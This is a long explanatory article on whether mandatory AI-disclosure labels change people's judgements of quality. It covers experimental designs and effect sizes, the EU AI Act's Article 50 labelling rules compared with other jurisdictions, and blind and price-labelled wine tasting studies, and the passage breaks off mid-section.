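# Do mandatory AI labels change how people judge quality? Evidence from blind and labelled tests of wine, art and AI-made work

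## What is a blind-versus-labelled experiment, and what does it measure?

Laws in several jurisdictions now require some publishers to tell their audience when AI made a picture, a recording or a text. A blind-versus-labelled experiment can test whether such a notice makes people think less of a picture. Researchers show the same picture to two groups, include the notice for only one of them, and compare the ratings. The method is older than generative AI. Wine researchers have hidden or changed the price on a bottle. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) describes an experiment in which some readers were told that a metaphor came from a famous poet, and others that the same metaphor came from a computer program.

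All these experiments separate two kinds of cue. Intrinsic cues are in the thing itself, such as the taste of a wine or the brushwork of a painting. Extrinsic cues are information about the thing, such as its price, origin or maker. A label saying that AI made a picture is an extrinsic cue. If ratings drop when people learn that AI made a work or helped to make it, the drop is called the AI disclosure penalty.

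### How researchers set up the test

In the blind condition people judge a work without knowing its origin, maker or price. In the labelled condition they judge it after receiving that information, which may be true or false. Published results disagree partly because researchers combine the two conditions in different ways.

A test with blind ratings alone can compare an AI-made picture with a painting, but it cannot show how a label affects the ratings of either. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) makes the same distinction for text, treating unlabelled AI writing as the right material for measuring AI's own effect and labelled writing as the right material for measuring the effect of disclosure. Even without a label, many viewers guess who made a work. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of more than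 11,000 people who had guessed the makers of 50 unlabelled pictures, and found that people were more inclined to credit a human with the picture they liked best.

Truthful labels come closest to what a law produces. But if every AI-made picture carries an AI label and every painting carries a human one, the work and the label change together, and nobody can tell which caused a difference in ratings. Comparing each work with itself, labelled and unlabelled, solves this problem. The food and wine researcher Goldstein did this in *Half-Blind Tasting*, using only truthful labels. He poured two glasses from two identical bottles, one with its price tag and label in view and the other in a brown paper bag, and asked people which wine they liked better. Any steady preference had to come from the tag and label. But the method cannot show how people would rate a $5 wine with a $50 tag, because each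 wine keeps its own tag.

To isolate the effect of a label, researchers need false labels. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had an AI system write two stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one story, either under the name of an invented American author, under the name of the AI system, or with no author line. The false human name was necessary because researchers can attribute a difference between the groups' average ratings to the name only if the same text appears under both names. Psychologists accept such deception and usually explain it to participants afterwards. Goldstein writes that economists mostly refuse to use it because they want participants in later experiments to keep trusting their instructions.

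A false label affects only readers who register it. Of Todasco and Cesare's 300 participants, 43 could not recall the story's stated author afterwards, and the researchers excluded them, as planned. This is defensible for studying the effect of a belief, but less useful for predicting the effect of a law, which also reaches readers who overlook the label. Excluding participants can also unbalance the groups. Among those who read one of the stories under the human name, 27% could not recall the stated author, compared with 12% of the other participants.

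Haverals and Martin compared judgements made blind, with truthful labels and with reversed labels. They used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles, and paired each with a GPT-4 version of the same exercise. Participants chose the passage that better matched the named style. The blind group's choices were the baseline for measuring how far truthful labels moved people away from the AI passages and how far reversed labels moved them towards those passages. One weakness is that the human label named Queneau, a celebrated writer, so it signalled prestige as well as human authorship. The researchers repeated the test with neutral wording, but only with AI models as judges.

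Some experimenters vary when people receive the information. In *Try it, you'll like it*, Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006) gave pub customers ordinary beer and beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never heard about the vinegar, another heard before tasting, and a third heard after tasting but before stating a preference. Knowing about the vinegar should affect both informed groups equally if it changes only what people are willing to say, but only the group told before tasting if it changes the taste itself. In another design, each person rates a work blind, learns who made it and rates it again. Popescu and colleagues did this with AI-generated images in a 2026 experiment that Chen and colleagues cite. This design measures how much each person's rating changes. But people may change their ratings the second time anyway, and asking again right after the disclosure gives them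 a fairly strong hint about what the researcher expects. A group that rates twice and learns nothing in between would show how much of the change is due to repetition.

A crossed design varies both the work and the label. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed real and AI-generated faces with no label, an AI label or a human label. They argue that changing only the image leaves the viewer's belief about its source to chance, while changing only the label cannot show whether the true source matters. They also recorded brain activity and eye movements, because a visible label lets participants guess the study's purpose and adjust their answers. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) also reports a crossed design, in which 505 participants read news comments, some containing a logical fallacy, under one of four source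 labels or none. The researchers therefore knew which comments deserved lower ratings, whereas nobody can say which rating of a painting is correct.

### The label effect, the content effect and d

Write M(A, AI) for the average rating of work A when it carries an AI label. The two effects are then simple subtractions:

Label effect for work A = M(A, AI) − M(A, human)

Content effect under the AI label = M(A, AI) − M(B, AI)

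The label effect is the difference in ratings when the same work is shown with different labels, and it is negative if the AI label lowers ratings. The content effect is the difference in ratings between different works shown with the same label or with none.

The following numbers are invented. Picture A came from an image generator and picture B from a human painter. Each of four groups of people rates one picture, shown with one label, on a scale from 1 to 7.

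| Invented average ratings | Label: "made by a human" | Label: "made with AI" | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A (in fact AI-made) | 5.2 | 4.8 | −0.4 |
| Picture B (in fact human-made) | 4.6 | 3.8 | −0.8 |
| Content effect (A minus B) | +0.6 | +1.0 | |

The label effect averages −0.6 across the two pictures, and the content effect averages +0.8 across the two labels. The interaction is the difference between the two label effects, −0.4 − (−0.8) = +0.4, which means the AI label lowers the weaker picture's rating more. Subtracting the two content effects gives the same figure, 1.0 − 0.6 = +0.4.

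If the researchers had used only truthful labels, they would have seen 4.8 for the AI picture and 4.6 for the painting, and might have concluded from the gap of 0.2 that neither the maker nor the label matters much. Adding the two cells with false labels shows that the AI picture had an advantage of 0.8 and that the label took away 0.6 of it.

Raw points are hard to compare across studies, because one team uses a seven-point scale and another a hundred-point scale. The standardised effect size, d, divides the difference by the spread of the ratings:

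d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their ratings. If s is 1.5 in the invented example, the label effect is d = −0.40 and the content effect is d = 0.53. If the ratings are bell-shaped, a d of −0.40 means the average rating under the AI label is higher than about 34% of the ratings under the human label. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

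The size of the content effect depends on which works the researchers picked. Replacing picture B with a careless scribble would increase it without any change in people's attitude to AI. Interactions are also hard to detect. The planning calculation in *Label Over Logic?* required 470 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a small one.

### "AI" compared with what?

The label effect above compares work labelled "made with AI" with work labelled "made by a human". Disclosure laws rarely produce that comparison. Mitrevska and colleagues note that the rules require disclosure of synthetic origin only, so a human painter doesn't have to declare anything, and work without an AI label usually has no label at all.

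The two contrasts can differ a good deal. If two more invented groups see no label and rate the pictures 5.1 and 4.4, then the AI label lowers ratings by 0.3 points on picture A and 0.6 on picture B, compared with no label. The average drop is 0.45, whereas the earlier contrast gave 0.6. The difference of 0.15 is how much the human label raised ratings. In an experiment with only the two labels, that increase is included in the AI penalty, so the result overstates what a mandate would do.

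The estimated effect of an AI label can even change sign depending on the comparison group. Todasco and Cesare's averages give d = −0.14 when the AI label is compared with the human name and d = +0.10 when it is compared with no name, though neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The unlabelled group is also an imperfect comparison, because removing the whole author line removed any sign that the story had an author. They suggest using "Author: Anonymous" instead.

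It is also uncertain who an unlabelled group believes made the work. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) presumed that most viewers would take unlabelled images for human work, because a majority of the images had looked human-made in a pretest. They list the lack of a direct check as a limitation. They also added a "mystery" group, whose members knew that some images were AI-made but not which ones. If audiences come to suspect AI everywhere, ordinary unlabelled viewing will become more like the mystery condition, and older estimates of the gap will become outdated.

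*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has a better design for predicting the effect of a mandate. A random sample of 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income. For about half of them, the article ended with a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it, worded to comply with current and proposed rules. The others read the article without that sentence.

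### One person, one label or both

Researchers can show each person a single label (a between-person design) or let each person rate some works under one label and some under the other (a within-person design). Within-person designs need fewer participants because everyone serves as their own comparison. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) explains that these designs also assume that nobody drops out between judgements, that nothing else changes over time, and that seeing one label does not affect judgements made under the other.

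The assumption about traces is the one most likely to fail here. List illustrates this with an experiment by Uri Gneezy about a car seller who lies about a defect. Of the people who read only about a lie that cost the buyer $250, 36% called it very unfair, compared with 18% of those who also read about a $1,000 lie. The smaller lie seemed less unfair next to the larger one, and an AI label may similarly look worse next to a human label. The human label may also look better. Horton and colleagues found that a painting labelled as human work scored higher when it followed an AI-labelled painting than when it followed another human-labelled one.

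The question format can have a similar effect. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) reports conflicting results from rating scales and from forced choices between two works. Haverals and Martin used a mixed design. Each person saw only one labelling scheme, so the blind group never saw the word "AI", but the labelled groups saw the human and AI labels side by side on every pair.

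The meaning of d also depends on the study design. In within-person studies, researchers often divide by the standard deviation of each person's difference between the two ratings. If the ratings under both labels are equally spread out, the differences are less spread out than the ratings only when the correlation between a person's two ratings is above 0.5. If the same people had supplied both ratings in the invented example, with a correlation of 0.9, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.67, and the same 0.6-point gap would give d = −0.89. Horton and colleagues' within-person figure of 0.51 is this kind of d, since it equals their t statistic, 5.52, divided by the square root of their 119 participants, so comparing it with a between-person d without conversion is a mistake.

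Each design resembles a different way people encounter labels, so neither gives the single correct estimate of a label's effect. Scrolling past a mixture of labelled and unlabelled pictures is something like a within-person experiment, while seeing one labelled illustration in an article is closer to a between-person one.

### Liking, quality, price and accuracy

Thinking the picture is worse can mean at least four things. Liking is how much a person enjoys the work. Judged quality is how good or skilful they think it is. Willingness to pay is how much they would pay for it. Belief in accuracy is whether they think what it shows or states is true.

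Enjoyment and willingness to pay can differ without anyone being inconsistent. A buyer may enjoy a picture as much as before and still offer less for it because a machine could make another in seconds. Horton and colleagues found a wider gap for price and skill than for their ratings as a whole, which a single averaged score would have hidden. Goldstein asked separately which wine people preferred and what they would pay for each. Even then, people only said what they would pay, which can differ from what they do pay. List describes a field experiment in which customers of a delivery service paid about 16 euros per tonne to offset carbon emissions; in a survey of the same customer group 10 to 11 months later, the average answer was 200 euros.

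Accuracy differs from the other three measures because a lower rating may be justified. An AI-made photograph of a flood is poor evidence that there was a flood, so a viewer who learns that AI made it is right to believe it less. But a label could also reduce trust in a text whose facts are correct, which Wang and colleagues count among the unintended harms of labelling. They asked separately about perceived accuracy, interest in the policy and support for it, since a reader can doubt a report and still favour what it proposes. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) measures persuasion directly, using an AI label and a human label in the same experiment. A drop on one of these measures is weak evidence of a drop on another.

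## What do the rules on AI labels require people to see?

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires a publisher to label an AI-generated video of a politician giving a speech, but allows the publisher to sell an AI-generated fantasy novel without telling readers that AI wrote it.

Article 50 sets different duties for providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own names, and deployers, which use those systems professionally, as a newspaper or an advertising agency might. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. Deployers must clearly tell people about deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest, no later than when a person first encounters the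 content. Providers must also let people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless that is obvious, but that notice applies to a conversation rather than a work someone might rate.

The marks that providers must add are almost invisible to audiences. Under the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), companies that sign the code will embed a watermark that people cannot perceive and, where the file format allows, add digitally signed metadata. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it gets only the watermark, and passages under 200 tokens (words or fragments of words) get neither. Providers must offer a way to detect the marks, but a viewer who doesn't use it sees an ordinary picture. A deployer therefore cannot rely on the hidden mark as its disclosure.

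Some deepfakes need no visible label because no deployer is involved. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Act does not cover a person who makes a deepfake privately and posts it on social media, unless they regularly earn money that way. Article 50 also places no labelling duty on platforms that only host other people's content.

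### Which pictures, videos and sounds need a label

The legal definition of "deepfake" covers AI-generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and that someone would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A photorealistic portrait of an invented person can therefore be a deepfake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or an advertisement in which mice argue about cheese cannot.

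This test depends on who is likely to see the content, whatever the publisher intended. A video may meet it if it would fool children or people who know little about AI, provided they could be expected to see it. Small changes usually don't count. A company can correct the colours in a photograph or put a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape, as long as the picture doesn't mislead people about the car.

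It is unclear how far this definition covers AI art. The European Commission lists artworks among the objects an image can resemble and treats how a thing was made as part of its authenticity, so an AI image that passes for a photograph of an oil painting might need a label. But an AI-generated cartoon of an existing picture of a historical event does not need one, and none of the Commission's examples of a deepfake is an ordinary AI-made painting or illustration. Many of the pictures researchers use to study attitudes to AI art probably fall outside the labelling duty.

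### Text, and the exception for editors

Text needs a label only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. This broad category includes politics, health, consumer safety and scientific developments that might be publicly debated. An AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision falls within it, but a fantasy novel does not. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm comparison, also excludes AI-written poems.

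Even text on public affairs needs no label if it meets two conditions. First, a competent person must have examined its substance, or an editor with the power to change or reject it must have exercised control. Second, a person or organisation must hold legal responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission sets fact-checking as the minimum, so correcting the grammar is not enough, and neither is a review by another AI system. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. A newspaper that meets both conditions can therefore print an AI-written article without a label.

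This exception affects what a reader can infer from the label. If publishers label only what they have to, a labelled article is one that nobody has both reviewed and taken responsibility for. A reader who knows the rule then has a good reason to trust that article less, whatever they think of AI. Bontcheva and colleagues write that the label should inform people about artificial origin and not about trustworthiness, but the exception makes it a sign of both. An experiment that shows the same text under two labels is unlikely to detect this effect, because few participants will know which texts are exempt.

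### The lighter duty for art, satire and fiction

Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous works, but they can choose a form of notice that suits the work and "does not hamper the display or enjoyment" of it. The Commission's examples include films with digitally de-aged actors and AI-generated music that resembles an existing artist's style.

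The stated reason, in recital 134 (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles), is freedom of expression and freedom of the arts and sciences. According to the excerpt that the European Commission publishes, disclosure should also respect the work's normal exploitation and maintain its "utility and quality". This is the closest the rules come to the subject of the experiments, but it most naturally means that a notice shouldn't get in the way, as a large logo over an actor's face would. The recital does not cover whether people enjoy a film less once they know that AI helped to make it.

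If knowing that AI was used makes people enjoy a work less, the duty to disclose and the duty not to hamper enjoyment could conflict when read literally. Even a discreet label in a corner tells viewers that AI was used, and for some, that knowledge may spoil the picture. Changing the label's size or position can't prevent this, because the audience still has to find out. The drafters more likely meant only that the label shouldn't physically intrude on the work, which deployers can control.

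The word "evidently" keeps the category narrow. The audience must be able to recognise the work as art, satire or fiction, and the European Commission excludes anything ambiguous. The ordinary labelling rules apply to a deepfake that both informs and entertains. A video that imitates a teleshopping channel, with simulated customers demonstrating a product, doesn't qualify even if it is creative.

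For works that qualify for the lighter duty, Bontcheva and colleagues allow a notice beside the video frame, in an exhibition leaflet, on an entrance ticket or on the packaging, and they also mention opening and end credits. Orrick reads the rules as ruling out end credits alone. That makes sense, because the lighter duty changes how AI use must be disclosed but not the deadline for disclosing it. Cinema audiences should therefore learn about the AI before or during the film, much as some drinkers in Lee, Frederick and Ariely's beer experiment were told about the vinegar before tasting.

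### What the label looks like

The Commission's guidelines interpret the Act but aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Six independent experts drew up the code, a voluntary set of practical measures. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign the code can use other methods, but they have to justify them.

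The code's main visual element is the capitalised abbreviation "AI". Deployers can design their own label around it or use one of three free EU icons:

- "AI GENERATED" is for content that AI produced entirely, with no human contribution apart from the prompt.
- "AI MODIFIED" is for existing human work that somebody partly altered with AI.
- A basic "AI" icon leaves room for a custom text or for further details that appear when the viewer taps or clicks.

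Viewers must be able to notice the label without taking any action. The code suggests placing it in the top right corner of an image. In a video, the label appears at the start, again after interruptions such as advertisements and, where possible, at regular intervals. In text, it appears at the top, near the headline or in a note about the publication at the beginning. Audio opens with a short spoken disclaimer in plain language. Deployers may vary the label's size, colour and typeface as long as people can still recognise it.

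Researchers tested several icon designs on users in several member states. People noticed all of them, but Bontcheva and colleagues report that versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear. The tests also covered understanding, trust and perceived authenticity. The code's description of the tests includes no measure of how much people liked the labelled content or how good they thought it was.

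### Since when, and with what penalties

Deployers have had to put visible labels on new deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text since 2 August 2026, with no transition period. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, gave providers of generative systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marking and a means of detection. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Older systems now have to meet the same standard as new ones. The December deadline concerned only hidden marks, so audiences will hardly have noticed the change.

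Deployers don't have to label deepfakes they made before 2 August 2026, so unlabelled deepfakes will lawfully circulate alongside labelled ones for some time. For text, the publication date counts, so an article that AI wrote in July needs a label if it appeared in September without editorial review. National authorities do most of the enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

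### How other jurisdictions differ

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, South Korea's AI Basic Act on 22 January 2026, and India's amended Information Technology Rules on 20 February 2026. California's legislature set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its AI Transparency Act. The table describes these four laws as they stood in early 2026, alongside the EU rules now in force.

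| Jurisdiction | What the rules cover | What the audience sees or hears | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Deepfakes; public-interest text without editorial review | "AI" icon, equivalent label or spoken notice | Professional users of AI |
| China | Synthetic text, audio, images, video and virtual scenes | Written, graphic or audible notice | AI services, platforms and people who post |
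| South Korea | Output of generative AI, with a stricter rule for realistic sound, images and video | Notice or label, which may be unobtrusive for creative works | Businesses that develop or offer AI |
| California | Images, video and audio from systems with more than a million monthly users | Visible notice only if the user chooses to add one | Providers of the AI systems |
| India | Realistic synthetic audio and visual material | Prominent label, or a spoken notice at the start of audio | Platforms and services that offer AI tools |

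For viewers, the rules differ most between China and California. China's measures place duties on nearly everyone between the AI system and the viewer. Platforms, for example, must check uploaded files for hidden marks and add a notice when they find one. California's act requires a hidden disclosure but makes a visible one optional, so viewers may never learn about the disclosure in the file. South Korea's rule for creative works closely resembles the European one.

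### What the EU rules are for

The EU rules are mainly meant to prevent deception. The European Commission names impersonation, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud as the risks, and also wants to protect democratic processes and trust in the information people receive. On its page about the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the Commission adds that people should be able to make informed decisions and adjust how far they trust and rely on AI.

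Neither statement of purpose mentions that a label might lower people's opinion of a work's quality. The Commission does discuss quality in one example, an AI-generated advertisement that makes a product look better than it is, but its concern is that buyers will be misled about the product. The rule may be working as intended if viewers believe a labelled video less, but it is a side effect if listeners only like a labelled song less.

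### Which experiments resemble these duties

Mitrevska and colleagues' experiment with realistic faces closely matches a case that the rules cover for images. Under the Commission's reading, a professional who publishes such a face as if it were a real person's has to label it, even if the person doesn't exist. The experiment's comparison between the AI label and no label is therefore the result relevant to the law.

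Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt tested a readable disclosure on an article about universal basic income, the sort of text that needs a notice under the European rules when nobody has reviewed it. They put the disclosure at the end of the article, which would no longer comply because the rules now call for it at the start.

Studies of literature match the rules less closely. Todasco and Cesare's short stories and Haverals and Martin's exercises in style are not public-interest text, so European publishers could print either without a label. These studies still show how readers react to learning that AI wrote something, which is useful if publishers disclose voluntarily or lawmakers extend the duty. An AI-generated song that imitates an existing artist can need a label under the lighter regime, but Article 50 doesn't require one for a song that doesn't pass for anything real.

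People judging work that has only a machine-readable mark are much like participants in a blind test. A watermark that nobody perceives cannot change their ratings until a platform, a detection tool or a journalist turns it into something they can see or hear.

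## What does a label do to the taste of wine?

To measure what a price tag adds to the taste of a wine, researchers need to know how people rate wine without one. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) reports 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States. Robin Goldstein, who later devised the half-blind test, organised the tastings. The 506 volunteers tried 523 wines costing $1.65 to $150 a bottle. The tasters and the people pouring knew only the colour of each wine. Before discussing the wines, tasters rated each one bad, okay, good or great, which the researchers coded from 1 to 4.

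### Do people prefer expensive wine when they don't know the price?

The researchers used a regression, an equation that predicts the rating from the price:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × ln(price) + b₂ × trained + b₃ × ln(price) × trained + error

Here "trained" is 1 for the roughly 12% of tasters who had some wine training, such as a sommelier course, and 0 for everyone else. The natural logarithm, ln, makes a rise from $5 to $10 count as much as a rise from $50 to $100. The slope is b₁ for untrained tasters and b₁ + b₃ for trained tasters.

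Untrained tasters liked expensive wines slightly less (slope −0.048). The effect is statistically significant but tiny. The equation predicts a rating of 2.23 for a $10 wine and 2.12 for a $100 wine, a difference of about four points on a 100-point scale. For trained tasters the slope was +0.09, so the same tenfold rise in price adds about seven points, but this slope is significant only at the 10% level. The evidence that the two groups differ is stronger (p = 0.015).

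Price alone explains about 0.1% of the variation in ratings, and adding training and its interaction with price raises the figure to 0.5%. Price is therefore a very poor guide to which wines an untrained person will enjoy. When the researchers also gave each taster a separate baseline, the equation explained 18%, so whether a taster is generous or strict matters far more than what the bottle cost. The result doesn't mean that all wines taste the same, because the other 82% includes real differences between wines as well as personal preferences and inconsistency, and this analysis cannot separate them.

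The slope for untrained tasters became steeper when the researchers dropped the cheapest and most expensive tenths of the wines, so a few bottles with extreme prices did not cause it. However, the tasters were volunteers and probably included a higher share of wine and food professionals than the general public.

In two experiments by Roman Weil, described by Goldstein and colleagues, tasters did only slightly better than guessing at telling two wines apart. They received three glasses, two of them holding the same wine, and had to find the odd one out. The two wines differed about tenfold in price. Tasters succeeded 41% of the time when the wines came from a good and a bad year, and 40% when one was a reserve bottling, against 33% for guessing. A 41% success rate would result if about one taster in nine could tell the wines apart and the rest guessed. Only about half of the tasters who chose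 correctly preferred the supposedly better wine, but most of them had probably guessed, which weakens this as evidence about preferences.

In a more recent experiment, drinkers noticed a difference between cheaper and more expensive wines but didn't find the expensive ones more pleasant. Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues (2021), in *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine*, served three Italian red wines costing 10, 32 and 65 Swiss francs to 140 visitors at a public event at the University of Basel. Without price information, visitors rated the more expensive wines as more intense, with averages of 2.73, 3.22 and 3.72 on a scale from 1 to 6. Their pleasantness ratings were 2.53, 2.68 and 2.36, which did not differ significantly. Werner and colleagues also cite blind tastings by Robert Ashton, in which members of another wine club showed no preference for the more expensive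 of six wines.

### The same wine at two prices

If people prefer expensive wine only when they can see its price, the price itself is probably responsible. In the best-known test of this, *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (2008), Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues gave 20 people small amounts of cabernet sauvignon inside a brain scanner. They told participants that there were five wines at five prices, and that the study was about how tasting time affects flavour. There were actually only three wines. According to NEJM Clinician's *or, at least, wines by their price tags*, one appeared at both $5 and $45, another at $10 and $90, and the third only at $35.

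Participants rated the same wine as more pleasant when they thought it cost more. The higher price also increased activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region that many neuroscientists associate with how pleasant an experience is. Werner and colleagues report that when participants tasted the wines without prices, their ratings were unrelated to the retail price.

The scans address the objection that people praise a $90 wine to avoid looking ignorant. Someone who was only being polite might change the rating without any change in this part of the brain. But the activity is an indirect sign of pleasure, and the same region could respond to the expectation of something good. In Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception*, Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, says he finds it hard to believe that the experience did not change, but that the team has no hard evidence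 that it did. He calls the increased activity "the only hard finding of the paper". Lee, Frederick and Ariely's beer experiment is separate evidence that the experience can change, since people who heard about the vinegar before tasting gave lower ratings than people who heard afterwards.

Twenty people is a small sample, although each person tasted the same wine at both prices, which makes the comparison more precise. The setting is a bigger problem, because participants received the wine through a tube and had little to judge it by except the price on a screen. Two of the wines were each shown at two prices, one nine times the other, and one price in each pair was false. These conditions are good for testing whether price can affect pleasantness at all, but they probably exaggerate the size of the effect at dinner.

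Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, repeated the task with 30 people and again found that identical wines seemed more pleasant at higher prices. Participants had to pay for the wine in some trials and drank it free in others, with no detectable difference in the price effect. Activity in the brain's valuation regions, which respond to rewards such as food and money, statistically accounted for part of the effect. Among 17 participants who also did a gambling task, those whose valuation regions responded more strongly to winning money also showed a stronger response to price in those regions.

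Werner and colleagues tested the effect outside the laboratory. Each visitor drank six small glasses, two of each wine. One glass of each had no price. The second glass of the middle wine always had its true price, while the second glasses of the cheap and expensive wines had either the true price or a false one. The false price was four times too high for the cheap wine and about four times too low for the expensive one. These are the average pleasantness ratings:

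| Wine | No price | True price | False price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 2.53 | 2.53 (10 francs) | 3.04 (40 francs) |
| Middle | 2.68 | 2.66 (32 francs) | not tested |
| Expensive | 2.36 | 2.60 (65 francs) | 2.36 (16 francs) |

Raising the stated price of the cheap wine from 10 to 40 francs increased its rating by 0.51 points (d = 0.34). Lowering the stated price of the expensive wine from 65 to 16 francs reduced its rating by 0.24 points (d = −0.16), which was not statistically significant. Neither false price caused a statistically significant change in intensity ratings. People may therefore have used the price to judge how good the wine was, but relied on their own senses to judge how intense it was.

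Disclosure laws require true labels, so the results for true prices deserve more attention than they usually get. Visitors who saw the correct prices still rated the three wines about equally pleasant. Ratings of the cheap and middle-priced wines were almost the same as in the blind tasting, and the expensive wine's rating was 0.24 higher. Only the false high price produced a clear effect. However, Werner and colleagues cite an experiment by Johan Almenberg and Anna Dreber in which seeing a high true price before tasting raised women's ratings but not men's, so true prices may sometimes have an effect too.

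These results are tentative. The increase for the cheap wine has a p-value of 0.02 in a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give just under 0.05. The researchers ran many comparisons without adjusting for how many they made, and they encourage others to repeat the study. They also didn't ask whether anyone had noticed drinking the same wine twice. The glasses were transparent, so a visitor could have compared the colours.

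### Does a bad label hurt more than a good one helps?

If people react more strongly to bad news about a product than to good news, studies of prestigious labels will underestimate the effect of an AI label.

Goldstein compared the effects of low and high prices in a half-blind test, where 53 people each tasted from two identical bottles, one of them in a paper bag. Of the 35 people who could see that one bottle was a $5 wine, 26% preferred it to the hidden one. Of the 18 who could see a $50 wine, 59% preferred it. If the tag and label had no effect, both figures should be near 50%. The cheap bottle fell 24 percentage points short of that, while the expensive one exceeded it by only 9. Goldstein calls the harmful effect of a low price a nocebo response and the beneficial effect of a high price a placebo response. He suggests that the nocebo response was stronger because people feel losses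 more keenly than gains, an idea from prospect theory, which describes how people make decisions under risk.

The good label had the larger effect, however, on the amounts people said they would pay. They offered $4.78 more for the visible $50 bottle than for the hidden one, and $2.19 less for the visible $5 bottle than for the hidden one. The good label's effect was also larger in percentage terms. People shown the $50 bottle offered $11.44 on average for the hidden one, so the good label added about 42%. People shown the $5 bottle offered $8.89 for the hidden one, so the bad label took off about 25%. Goldstein warns against comparing the dollar amounts directly, because the visible price also affects what people think the hidden bottle is worth.

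Even the difference in choices is weak evidence. The budget for $50 wine limited this group to 18 people, so its result of 59% is compatible with a true figure between about 37% and 78%. That range includes 74%, the expected figure if the placebo response were as strong as the nocebo response. The group's preference for the visible bottle was not statistically significant.

The experiment also has problems that larger groups would not solve. The two groups drank different wines. Each visible bottle showed both a price and a label, so either could have influenced people. Participants had to choose one of two identical wines and couldn't say that they liked both equally. They were graduate students and professors of economics at Berkeley, who are not typical wine buyers. They usually spent around $15 on a bottle, and a test with $10 and $100 wines might have given a different result. Goldstein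 describes the experiment as a pilot and lists most of these drawbacks.

Schmidt and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. A week after the scans, their participants tasted the wines blind and gave an average rating of 5.03. In the scanner, the average had been 4.19 with a price of €3 and 5.21 with a price of €18. The low price seems to have reduced pleasantness by 0.83, while the high price added only 0.18. But if people rated more generously on the day of the blind tasting, the baseline is too high, which makes the drop from the low price look too large and the gain from the high price too small. The reported statistical test can't confirm the asymmetry, because it subtracts the same blind rating from both priced ratings and so shows only that people liked the wines more at €18 than at €3.

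In Werner and colleagues' study, by contrast, a false high price clearly raised the wine's ratings, while a false low price did not clearly lower them. The researchers suggest that the smells, noise and colours of a lively event may have weakened the influence of price. That could explain a smaller effect overall, but not why only the harm from a low price would weaken. The difference may instead come from the wines themselves. The researchers only raised the price of the cheap wine and only lowered that of the expensive one, so the study can't separate the effect of the direction of the price change from the effect of the wine.

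Raising and lowering a wine's stated price may have equally strong effects on its rating. One effect can be statistically significant and the other not, even when the two are about the same size. If the false prices had raised one wine's rating exactly as much as they lowered the other's, the average rating would be the same under false prices as under true ones. Werner and colleagues tested for a difference between those averages and found no significant one (p = 0.42), so their data don't show that raising the price has a stronger effect than lowering it.

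A fourth experiment suggests that the effect of raising a wine's price depends on the starting price. *The impact of wine tasters’ expectations on wine quality ratings and willingness-to-pay* (Masset and Raub, 2023) cites work by Giovanni Mastrobuoni and colleagues in which raising the price from low to medium improved opinions of the wine, but raising it again to high had no significant effect. People might treat a very low price as a warning and any higher price as acceptable. This would fit Goldstein's choices and Schmidt and colleagues' averages, but not the Basel results, where the cheap wine did no worse at its true price of 10 francs than with no price. So wine research does not yet support a general rule that bad labels have a larger effect than good ones.

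### Wine from the wrong place

A label naming a region with a poor reputation is a closer parallel to an AI label than a price is, because a price varies along a scale and an AI label is either present or absent. Like an AI label, the region label is also true and puts the product in a category that some people look down on.

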